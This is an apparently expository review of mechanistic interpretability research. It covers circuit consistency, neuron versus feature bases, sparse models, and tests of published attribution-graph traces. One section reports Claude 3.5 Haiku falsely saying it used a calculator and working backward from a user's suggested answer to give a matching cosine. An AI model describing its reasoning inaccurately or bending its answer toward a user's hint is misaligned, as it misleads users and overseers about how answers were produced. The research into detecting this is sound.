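A circuit for addition should be similar for different sums, and removing it should harm addition more than it harms other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both properties in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, multiple-choice science questions and the Mary and John sentences.

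For each task, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts by keeping the top 10% of units. The task's circuit, $S$, contained the units that appeared in at least half of these. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and there are $n$ prompts, then

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

For example, if each prompt's circuit has ten units and eight of them are in the task's circuit, reuse is 80%.

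They measured how specific a circuit is to its task by comparing the damage to that task from ablating its own circuit with the average damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the others lowers it by an average of 25 points, the specificity gap is 35 points. A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit harms performance no more than ablating another task's circuit does on average.

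They found circuits with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a unit between two prompts by the average slope of the answer's score, much as Marks and colleagues did. RelP instead uses the slope from a simplified version of the model that freezes attention patterns and other nonlinear parts.

| Units | Median reuse (EAP-IG, RelP) | Specificity gap in points (EAP-IG, RelP) |
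|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 |

Circuits of large components recur from prompt to prompt, but they are nearly the same for every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were whole MLP layers. These layers may do general work that every task needs. Circuits of neurons are specific to the task but hardly recur. Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

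Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Reuse was only slightly higher than for neurons, and far lower than for large components. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Learned features therefore did not give circuits that were both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary because it comes from one model. They did not test transcoders.

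Low reuse doesn't show that the model solves the task differently each time. In the sum 36 + 59, the trace goes through a lookup feature for 6 and 9. Only about 2% of random sums have one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, so this feature could never reach the threshold of half the prompts, even if the model always added the same way. Features for other pairs of digits would do the same job in other sums. Recognising the common method would require grouping these features by role, which brings back the problems of labelling and grouping.

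High specificity can also mislead. On the Mary and John sentences, ablating the task's own neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that attention heads do most of the computation on these sentences in GPT-2. Ranking neurons by importance always produces a top group, even if none of them affects the task.

The two methods also found different circuits for the same task, with an overlap of 0.23 for large components and 0.16 for neurons. (The overlap is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either, so two circuits of 100 units with an overlap of 0.23 share about 37.) The components that EAP-IG found for two *different* tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed these circuits more than the choice of task did.

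Some disagreement is reasonable, because the methods estimate importance in different ways and a cut-off at the top 10% exaggerates small differences in ranking. But the rankings themselves were only weakly correlated (0.36). A researcher who used only one of these methods would not see that the other gives different results.

### The case for raw neurons

Using neurons avoids one source of disagreement. They are already part of the model, so there is no second model to train, no dictionary to choose and no reconstruction error. Researchers moved away from neurons because they seemed hard to interpret and circuits made of them seemed too large.

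In January 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that the second problem was partly a mistake in how others had measured neurons. Earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP layer, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before that matrix. The nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which makes the model more likely to use them as units. With this change, the circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller.

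The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until the researchers also replaced the usual way of estimating importance with RelP. This closed the gap and produced the nearly perfect circuits of about 200 neurons. RelP also needs only one backward pass through the model, while the older method used ten. The comparison was fair to the SAEs because their circuits could include error nodes. The researchers ran the final tests on the original model, with sentences they had not used to find the circuits.

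However, part of this result depends on RelP, and Li and Subramani's study shows how much neuron circuits change with the method. Using the model's own units removes the doubt about the dictionary, but it is still uncertain which units to include.

Researchers at the company Goodfire went further in late 2026 and argued that neurons are also easy to read. Cammarata says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. In this account, a neuron that seems to have several unrelated functions usually started with one and gained related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

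A neuron in a modern model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats the two sides separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these sides had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more direct tests. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these MLPs raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict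 the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison, because random text rarely resembles what activates a neuron. The 73% figure is better evidence for tracing, because it shows that a description captures much of what the rest of the model uses. But that figure applies only to strong activations, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated functions.

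Critics questioned how general the results are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share to someone reading a trace, since every neuron could be another node.

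The choice of text matters too. Researchers began studying circuits partly to explain harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. A small rise in average loss on ordinary text doesn't show that the discarded neurons are unimportant in those situations. Traces made of learned features have the same weakness, as the large error nodes in the scrambled jailbreak showed.

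Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer a more limited defence of neurons, suited to explaining single answers. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel.

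Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. So even a neuron that can add several concepts may add only one in a given answer, which is enough for a trace of that answer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a neuron trace of a recalled fact may be readable at each node but still very long.

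### Comparing neurons with learned features

Ameisen and colleagues had reached a less favourable view of neurons in 2025. They compared transcoder features with thresholded neurons, setting weak neuron activations to zero to get a sparse set. The transcoders scored better on an interpretability test in which a language model had to match texts to features or neurons. They also had better graph completeness and replacement scores, so less of the influence in their graphs came from error nodes.

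This seems to contradict the later results, but the researchers measured different things.

| Comparison | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues: transcoder features and thresholded neurons | How easily a language model could tell what activates a unit, and how much of the graph came from error nodes | Features did better |
| Arora and colleagues: SAE features and neurons | How few units could preserve a behaviour, or remove it when ablated | About equal |
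| Li and Subramani: SAE features and neurons | How often units recur across prompts, and whether they affect only one task | About equal |
| Tigges and colleagues: neurons only | How much loss rises without weak activations, and how well descriptions predict strong ones | No comparison with features |

A circuit that scores well on ablation tests can still be hard to interpret. Units that are easy to interpret can also misrepresent the network's computation, as when the CLT skipped a step in the Boolean network.

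The graph scores also favour transcoders because they are trained to reconstruct the MLP's output from a few active units, which has little to do with what those units mean. Ordinary training doesn't push a model to do this with its neurons, so discarding the weak ones leaves much of the MLP's output unaccounted for, though Shabalin and Piotrowski's result suggests that some of what is lost doesn't affect the answer.

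None of these comparisons tests whether a neuron trace and a feature trace describe the same steps. Arora and colleagues came closest when they traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas in Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues had found similar steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with transcoder features. This agreement is encouraging because transcoder errors can't explain the neuron results. But the two groups studied different models, and Arora and colleagues already knew which steps to look for.

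### Models trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse models so that the models' own units would be easier to trace, rather than looking for better units in an ordinary model. Training forces most of the weights to be zero, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

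Each circuit was the smallest set of units found that could still do a task well while every other unit was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same loss. Because the units and connections belong to the model itself, a trace has no error nodes and needs no transcoder. The 12-node circuit for closing quotation marks is small enough for a person to follow every connection.

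A model trained with sparse weights takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. At a given size, sparser weights make the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The models they explained were therefore far weaker than the ones people use.

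Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their validation falls short of causal scrubbing. Their ablations show that a circuit is sufficient and necessary, but don't test the description of what happens inside it. For example, a unit described as recording only the type of quotation mark might also carry other information that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues did patch individual units, but that is a weaker check than causal scrubbing, which makes every swap that the description permits at once.

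Small circuits don't remove the identifiability problem either. Finding one small circuit doesn't rule out others of similar size that would also work, although having fewer connections should leave fewer rivals. In the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing model, with learned maps that translate between the two at each layer, so that a change to a readable unit in the sparse model can carry over to the ordinary one. The early results were promising, but a sparse model trained this way is an imitation, like a transcoder, and may reach the same answers by different steps.

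## Do the best-known explanations of particular answers hold up?

The most widely cited traces come from a study in which Lindsey and colleagues explained answers by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that attribution graphs gave them insight they judged satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers call them a biased sample. Even if every published explanation is right, these successes don't measure how reliable the method is in general.

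The researchers named and grouped the features before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust the names to fit the results.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also use a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it does both.

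In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group called "say a capital". Both branches lead to a "say Austin" group and to the output. The graph also has a shortcut, made up of positive edges that run directly from Dallas to Austin.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on the Texas features. These results are good evidence for two separate branches, but they don't distinguish the two-step route through Texas from the direct shortcut to Austin, because both start at Dallas.

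Swapping the middle step is a better test. The researchers traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, the swap should not have produced that answer. Swaps to places that aren't US states needed stronger activations.

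A similar swap worked in arithmetic. The lookup feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in academic citations, where it helps the model predict the year of a journal volume. In one case, the volume number was 36, the year before the journal's founding was 1959, and the answer was 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the answer to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

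The Sacramento result still doesn't show how much of the original support for "Austin" came through the Texas route. Suppose the Texas route adds 1 to the score for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 4. If the researchers activate California strongly enough to add 6 to the score for "Sacramento", the model outputs "Sacramento", even though four fifths of the support for "Austin" came through the shortcut.

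Other researchers have checked this case the most thoroughly. Arora and colleagues traced the question through neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and their method returned 257 of them. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named capitals of other states. Steering the sixth, for the word "state", did not change the top answer.

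They also steered one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this kind, and in most of them the top answer changed from the capital to the state. This fits the two-step account well, since a model that can't do the second step should give the result of the first.

The middle step also seems to be common. Patel and colleagues looked for it in 100 graphs, half of them for questions about countries rather than US states, and all but one contained features for it, though their automatic method had failed to group those features in two of the other 99. Most of Birardi and Paulo's swaps between states succeeded. Together, these results make two-step recall the best supported of the famous cases, but how much the shortcut contributes is still unknown.

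### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, writing the line word by word and finding a rhyme only when it reached the end.

The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the line break before the second line. At that line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", several words before either word could end the line. These features then promote "rabbit" at the end of the line. They also appear in the graph for the earlier word "like", where they activate features for comparisons. On this account, the model picks a word to end on and then writes a line that leads to it.

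To test the location, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a "green" feature from another poem, repeating this at each position in the text. The intervention affected the last word only when applied at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the wording before it. These two results are the strongest evidence for the account, because general damage to the model would not depend so strongly on position or produce a new line that fits the alternative word.

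They also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. This shows that a feature at the line break can control the ending, but the intervention was stronger than an ordinary plan. For example, after a first line ending in "fall", the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green", which doesn't rhyme. Without the intervention, it ended the line with "all".

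Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The dictionary may lack features for some words, or Haiku may not always plan. We can't tell which from the graphs, so we can conclude only that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance.

*What's the plan?* (2026), which compares planning across a range of models, objects that the original evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes a stress test on open models that it estimates are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Haiku. The comparisons include random controls and steering without a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). If these changed the rhyme just as well, the original intervention would be weak evidence about the particular features. The test also searches for planning features by their decoder vectors instead of tracing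 back from a finished line, so it can show whether such features control a rhyme, but not whether a graph would have found them.

### Planning in models of different sizes

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen argue that signs of a future word inside a model aren't enough to show planning. A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need to plan, yet a researcher could easily predict its later outputs from its activations. They say a model plans for a word only if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions.

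- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce the word later, beyond the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write something beforehand that makes the word fit.

For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", which may later cause it to write "Austin". But it would write "is" next whether or not it represented "Austin", so the second condition isn't met.

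Their simplest test is the choice between "a" and "an". A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". They tried this on five models from the open-weight Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always chose "a", and the other two fell in between.

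The graphs contain "accountant" features that activate features for saying "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the models worse at producing "an" but hardly affected "a", which they choose by default. When a model had failed to say "an", multiplying its planning features by five greatly improved the result, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features by five did not help.

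An "accountant" feature might instead favour the output "an" directly, because the two happen to point in similar directions. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passes through other features, as the graph shows. Few tests of published traces check the intermediate steps in this way.

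The results for couplets differed from Haiku's. The researchers collected 985 first lines, and the largest model completed about 60% with a proper rhyme. Its graphs mostly show little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound needed for the rhyme.

To test for forward planning, researchers intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and activating those for another. In the larger models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. So the first condition holds at least in part.

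To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under this intervention, then compared how often the steered model finished each with the new rhyme. If the model had written the new line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often from the new line. It produced the rhyme about equally often from both. The larger models showed some signs of more local planning, where a feature for a coming word such as "night" could lead to a phrase like "in the night", but such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

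The Qwen results reproduce the forward half of the rhyme finding but not the backward half. Haiku may plan in a way that the Qwen models don't, so the Haiku trace could still be right. Only Anthropic can repeat the original experiment, because Haiku's weights aren't public. The Qwen study is also not fully independent, because Ameisen led the work on the original method too.

### Calculating an answer or working back from a hint

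Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but those steps may not be what produced the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school. The graph instead showed the separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size.

They then compared three longer problems. In the first, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

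In the third problem, Haiku again had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, this value depends on the user's 4 and on the 5 in the next step. Haiku appears to have divided 4 by 5 to find the cosine that would lead to the user's answer.

The true cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so 0.8 is fairly close. Someone who checked only the number might have thought the model had calculated it.

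Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved the answer away from 0.8, as expected from the graph. The researchers also changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, Haiku always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and gave the correct answer, sometimes after second-guessing.

This last experiment is the most convincing evidence that Haiku follows the hint. Anyone can run it without a trace by changing the suggestion and reading the replies. The graph adds an explanation of how Haiku uses the hint, which the interventions support.

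The claim about the cosine problem without a hint is weaker because it rests on the absence of a calculation from the graph, and a trace is better evidence that a step occurred than that it didn't. The calculation might be in the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be doing something they can't see, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines.

It's also unclear why the model used the hint. The researchers suspect that features for flattering the user or following hints are involved, but because the attention patterns are frozen, the trace can't show why the model attended to the hint. They also chose the prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, which is easier than auditing a model without knowing what is wrong. Hanna and Ameisen couldn't try to reproduce the case in Qwen-3 because the models they studied struggle with such tasks.

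### What other groups found

Another way to check a trace is to compare it with a mechanism that researchers already know from other methods. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the given one and promote years after it.

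Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and traced this prompt. The most influential features promoted larger numbers, and the examples that activated them most strongly came from texts with increasing dates or quantities. In that sense, the method found the right mechanism without the careful experiments that the earlier work needed.

In detail, the features behave differently from the neurons. The neurons respond to the year in the prompt, so they promote different numbers after 1711 than after 1790. The top feature for one output promotes numbers above about 60 almost regardless of the year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Some features are very narrow. One contributes only when the given year ends in a number from 6 to 14, and another only when it ends in 11. Together, many narrow features could produce the right answers like entries in a table, whereas the neurons seem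 to make a more general comparison.

Other features had no clear counterpart in the earlier account. One promotes even numbers after odd ones and is also active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Another promotes small numbers, which seems the opposite of what the task requires.

These differences might mean that the CLT breaks one general mechanism into special cases. But Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, while the earlier work combined many, and Goodfire suggests that averaging over prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The neuron account may also have missed real features, such as the one for even numbers, so we can't assume it is complete.

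Other replications appear in the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues. Lin (2025) announced the report in August 2025 in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* on Neuronpedia, a public website where people can make and explore graphs. By then, visitors had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site, and Anthropic had used the public tools to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

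According to the joint report, the replications reproduced many of the original findings and produced generally sensible graphs, though some parts were missing and nobody could interpret others. It is useful to know that the method works outside Anthropic and on models that anyone can download, but "many" is too vague to give a success rate. The 7,000 graphs also provide little evidence about faithfulness, because making a graph doesn't test whether it is faithful.

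Finding a similar graph in another model is most informative when the two research groups use different methods, as in the Dallas case, where one group used neurons. If both groups use transcoders, their graphs may share the same mistake, such as leaving out an intermediate step.

### Predicting mistakes from the shape of a graph

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems in written steps, made a graph for each step, and trained a classifier to predict from the graph whether the step was wrong.

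The classifier receives numerical summaries, such as how many features are active, how strong they are, how densely they are connected, and how confident the model is in its output. Its inputs don't include the features' names. Zhao and colleagues measured its success with the AUROC multiplied by 100, which is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100.

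| Problems | Graphs, trained on the same kind of problem | Best method without graphs | Graphs, trained on one other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 55.1–69.6 |
| True-or-false logic | 75.9 | 58.8 | 45.8–61.6 |
| School word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 | 44.4–57.0 |

The graphs did better than every other method, including simple classifiers trained on the model's activations, on all three kinds of problem. They therefore contain information about mistakes beyond what those classifiers extracted.

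A classifier that ranks steps well can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. In the logic problems, only 0.2% of steps were wrong. When set to catch 95% of the errors, the classifier also flagged 79% of the correct steps. Out of 10,000 steps, it would catch 19 of the 20 wrong ones and raise about 7,900 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues also consider the method too computationally intensive to be a practical checker.

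A graph can predict mistakes this well without being faithful. Suppose that a transcoder needs more features to imitate an MLP when the input is unusual, and that the model makes more mistakes on unusual inputs. The number of features in a graph would then help predict mistakes even if every edge in the graph were false.

The results give some reason to think such indirect signs matter here. Removing the measures of how the graph is connected lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the measures of the features' activity and influence lowered it to 88.3. The classifier also transferred poorly between kinds of problem, so it hadn't found a general pattern of faulty reasoning. Compared with training on each kind separately, training on all three at once worked nearly as well for arithmetic, slightly better for word problems, and worse for logic.

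Zhao and colleagues replaced Llama's MLPs with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and analysed the modified model, so their graphs describe that model's computation. The original Llama may have made the same mistake for a different reason.

In two cases, they did use a graph to find a way to correct the model's mistake. While working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The graph showed an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected the other mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

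The first repair is good evidence that the feature pushed the model towards multiplying. But a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the output, so suppressing it can stop the model from writing the wrong operation without revealing why the model was about to choose it. Two selected repairs also can't show that most graphs identify the cause of a mistake.

### Small models and single words

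Apart from Haiku, the models in these studies are small and open-weight, ranging from GPT-2 small to Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters. Haiku was a lightweight model even in 2024. All these models are far less capable than the frontier models of late 2026, which can work on a task for hours and write very long chains of reasoning.

Stronger models may have clearer mechanisms. Among the Qwen-3 models, planning was easier to find in the larger ones. But stronger models may also have more mechanisms running at once, and Lindsey and colleagues already found several parallel paths on almost every prompt in Haiku. Evidence from these older models doesn't settle which effect is larger. It also doesn't show whether 2026 system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) contain traces of this kind, or whether any such traces would pass the same tests.

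Hanna and Ameisen note that outside researchers also have few public transcoders for large models, and that work on open models with more than 8 billion parameters is still rare.

The examples are also short. Each graph explains one token, such as "Austin" or "rabbit", usually after a prompt of at most a few dozen words. The joint report lists tracing through thousands of tokens as an open question. Many of the decisions people want explained, such as why a model refused a request or gave certain advice, can't be reduced to one word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction in the model's activations that represents the whole decision, but researchers have rarely tried this, and they would first have to show that the direction causes the behaviour.

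## Does an explanation have to be fully faithful to be useful?

The trace of the Dallas question is the best supported of the famous cases, but it still leaves out most of what the model did. A complete trace would be as long as the model's own arithmetic, and nobody would learn anything by reading it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, link understanding to compression. We understand a set of observations when we have a shorter account from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. Being shorter isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. An explanation therefore has to simplify, but some simplifications make it false.

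### Useful falsehoods

An idealisation is an assumption that people know to be false but use anyway. For example, the school formula for the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

where $L$ is the pendulum's length and $g$ the strength of gravity. It assumes that the swing is very small. If the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, the true time is about 0.2% longer than the formula gives, and at 90 degrees it is 18% longer. An error of 0.2% is hard to notice with a stopwatch, but a clock would drift by almost three minutes a day. Whether the idealisation is harmless depends on the size of the swing and on what someone wants to do with the answer.

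Attribution graphs contain idealisations too, such as frozen attention patterns and constant error terms. Researchers made these assumptions deliberately, so they know to distrust the graph when an intervention is likely to shift attention. But if a transcoder has memorised an answer that the model calculates, that is an unintended error rather than an idealisation. Readers can't allow for it because the memorised feature looks like any other node.

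Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a related distinction between "ontic" explanations, which refer to things that really exist in the model, and "epistemic" ones, which may use convenient fictions to make its behaviour predictable. They count only ontic explanations as mechanistic interpretability. They also think that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose, and quote a saying that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". These views are compatible, because an explanation can leave out detail without referring to anything that doesn't exist in the model.

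An explanation can also be true at one level of description and leave another unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr. For a model that multiplies, the computational level is the task of finding the product, the algorithmic level is the series of steps, and the implementation level is the matrix arithmetic. "The model multiplies the two numbers" can be true whatever steps the model takes, but "the model looks up the answer" is a claim about the steps and is false if the model calculates.

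The paper defines faithfulness at the algorithmic level, as a close match between the explanation's intermediate activations and the model's at each layer. This definition is too lenient if taken literally, because the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the Boolean network matched the activations at every layer and still skipped a step. Elsewhere, the paper also requires the causal structure to agree at each stage, which would rule out that CLT.

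### Why Austin and not Sacramento?

Many "why" questions imply a comparison. "Why did the model answer Austin?" could mean "why Austin and not Sacramento?" or "why Austin and not Texas?", and these have different answers. Philosophers call explanations that answer such questions contrastive.

The comparison helps to decide what a trace can leave out. If two tokens have logits $z_A$ and $z_B$, the ratio of their probabilities is

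$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{\,z_A - z_B}$$

so anything that adds the same amount to both logits makes no difference to the ratio. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Contribution from | Austin | Sacramento | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas features | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "Say a capital" features | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Error node | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Austin's logit is 2 higher than Sacramento's, which makes Austin about seven times as probable, and the whole difference comes from the Texas features. Austin's logit is 3 higher than Texas's, and that difference comes from the "say a capital" features. The error node has no effect on either comparison, so a researcher who needs only these two can ignore it, even though it supplies a sixth of Austin's total logit.

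The comparison can also be between two prompts. When Anthropic studied multiple-choice questions with a harmful purpose, it had to explain why adding a harmful sentence changed the model's choices, but not how the model knew the facts.

Some comparisons need information that an ordinary graph doesn't include. For example, explaining why the model answered instead of declining requires looking at the "can't answer" features that were inactive.

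### A product that the model calculated

Suppose a model answers "17 × 6 =" with 102 by calculating 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42 and adding them. But the trace shows a single feature for "17 × 6" that leads directly to "102", as if the model had memorised the answer.

This mistake may do no harm when predicting the next answer. Both accounts predict 102 if someone asks again, and they agree on every other product the model gets right, assuming the memorised table includes it. Someone who cares only about a hundred ordinary products could predict every answer correctly from the false trace.

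However, the trace is useless to someone who wants to know whether the model can reason about numbers or has only seen the answers before, because it is wrong on that point. Even if it had a high replacement score and accurate labels for everything else, it would lead to the wrong conclusion.

The two accounts also predict different failures. Suppose the model wrongly takes 7 × 6 to be 48. If it calculates, it will answer 108 for 17 × 6, 168 for 27 × 6 and 288 for 47 × 6, each 6 too high. If it uses a table, an error in one entry is no reason to expect the same error in the others. Someone who believed the trace might correct the entry for 17 × 6 and think the problem was solved.

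These errors would also show which account is right. If the table's entries were independent and each had a 1% chance of being too high by exactly 6, the chance of the other two errors after the first would be only 1 in 10,000. If the model calculates its answers, the other two are almost certain. Until someone sees these errors, correct answers are no evidence either way, because both accounts make them equally likely.

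The opposite mistake can be more dangerous. If a trace shows a calculation when the model has only memorised the answers, people may trust the model on new problems that it then gets wrong.

### Traces as leads

One response is that a trace doesn't have to be right to be useful, because researchers can use it to form a hypothesis and then test that hypothesis by other means. Suppose one trace in four points to a real mechanism, one unaided guess in fifty does, and each takes a day to check. Even though three quarters of the traces are wrong, a researcher using them would find a mechanism every four days on average, compared with every fifty days by guessing.

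This position has the best record in practice. In a language model with billions of parameters, not knowing where to look often hinders researchers more than a few wrong ideas do. For example, researchers got the unexpected idea that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses some rhymes in advance from a graph.

But the later tests have to be able to fail, unlike interventions that are bound to agree with the trace. A researcher can also rescue a hypothesis by adding exceptions whenever a prediction fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, borrow a remedy from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that good explanations are hard to vary. They express this with the score

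$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score.

When the features for 9 were reversed in the sum 36 + 59, one might have expected the model to give 92, but it gave 91. Suppose someone adds a special rule that makes this result 16 times as probable. This raises the first term of the score by 4 bits (log₂ 16 = 4). If the rule takes 10 bits to write down, the score has a net fall of 6 bits, so the rule isn't worth adding.

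Traces used as leads can also miss mechanisms. Researchers can rule out a false lead with a day of testing, but testing won't uncover a missed mechanism, because they never check one that doesn't appear in any trace.

### The case for knowing the actual steps

Others want much more than leads. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the field's aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. According to *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online overview of safety research, this kind of understanding would let people predict what a model will do in new situations and check with high confidence whether its goals are the intended ones.

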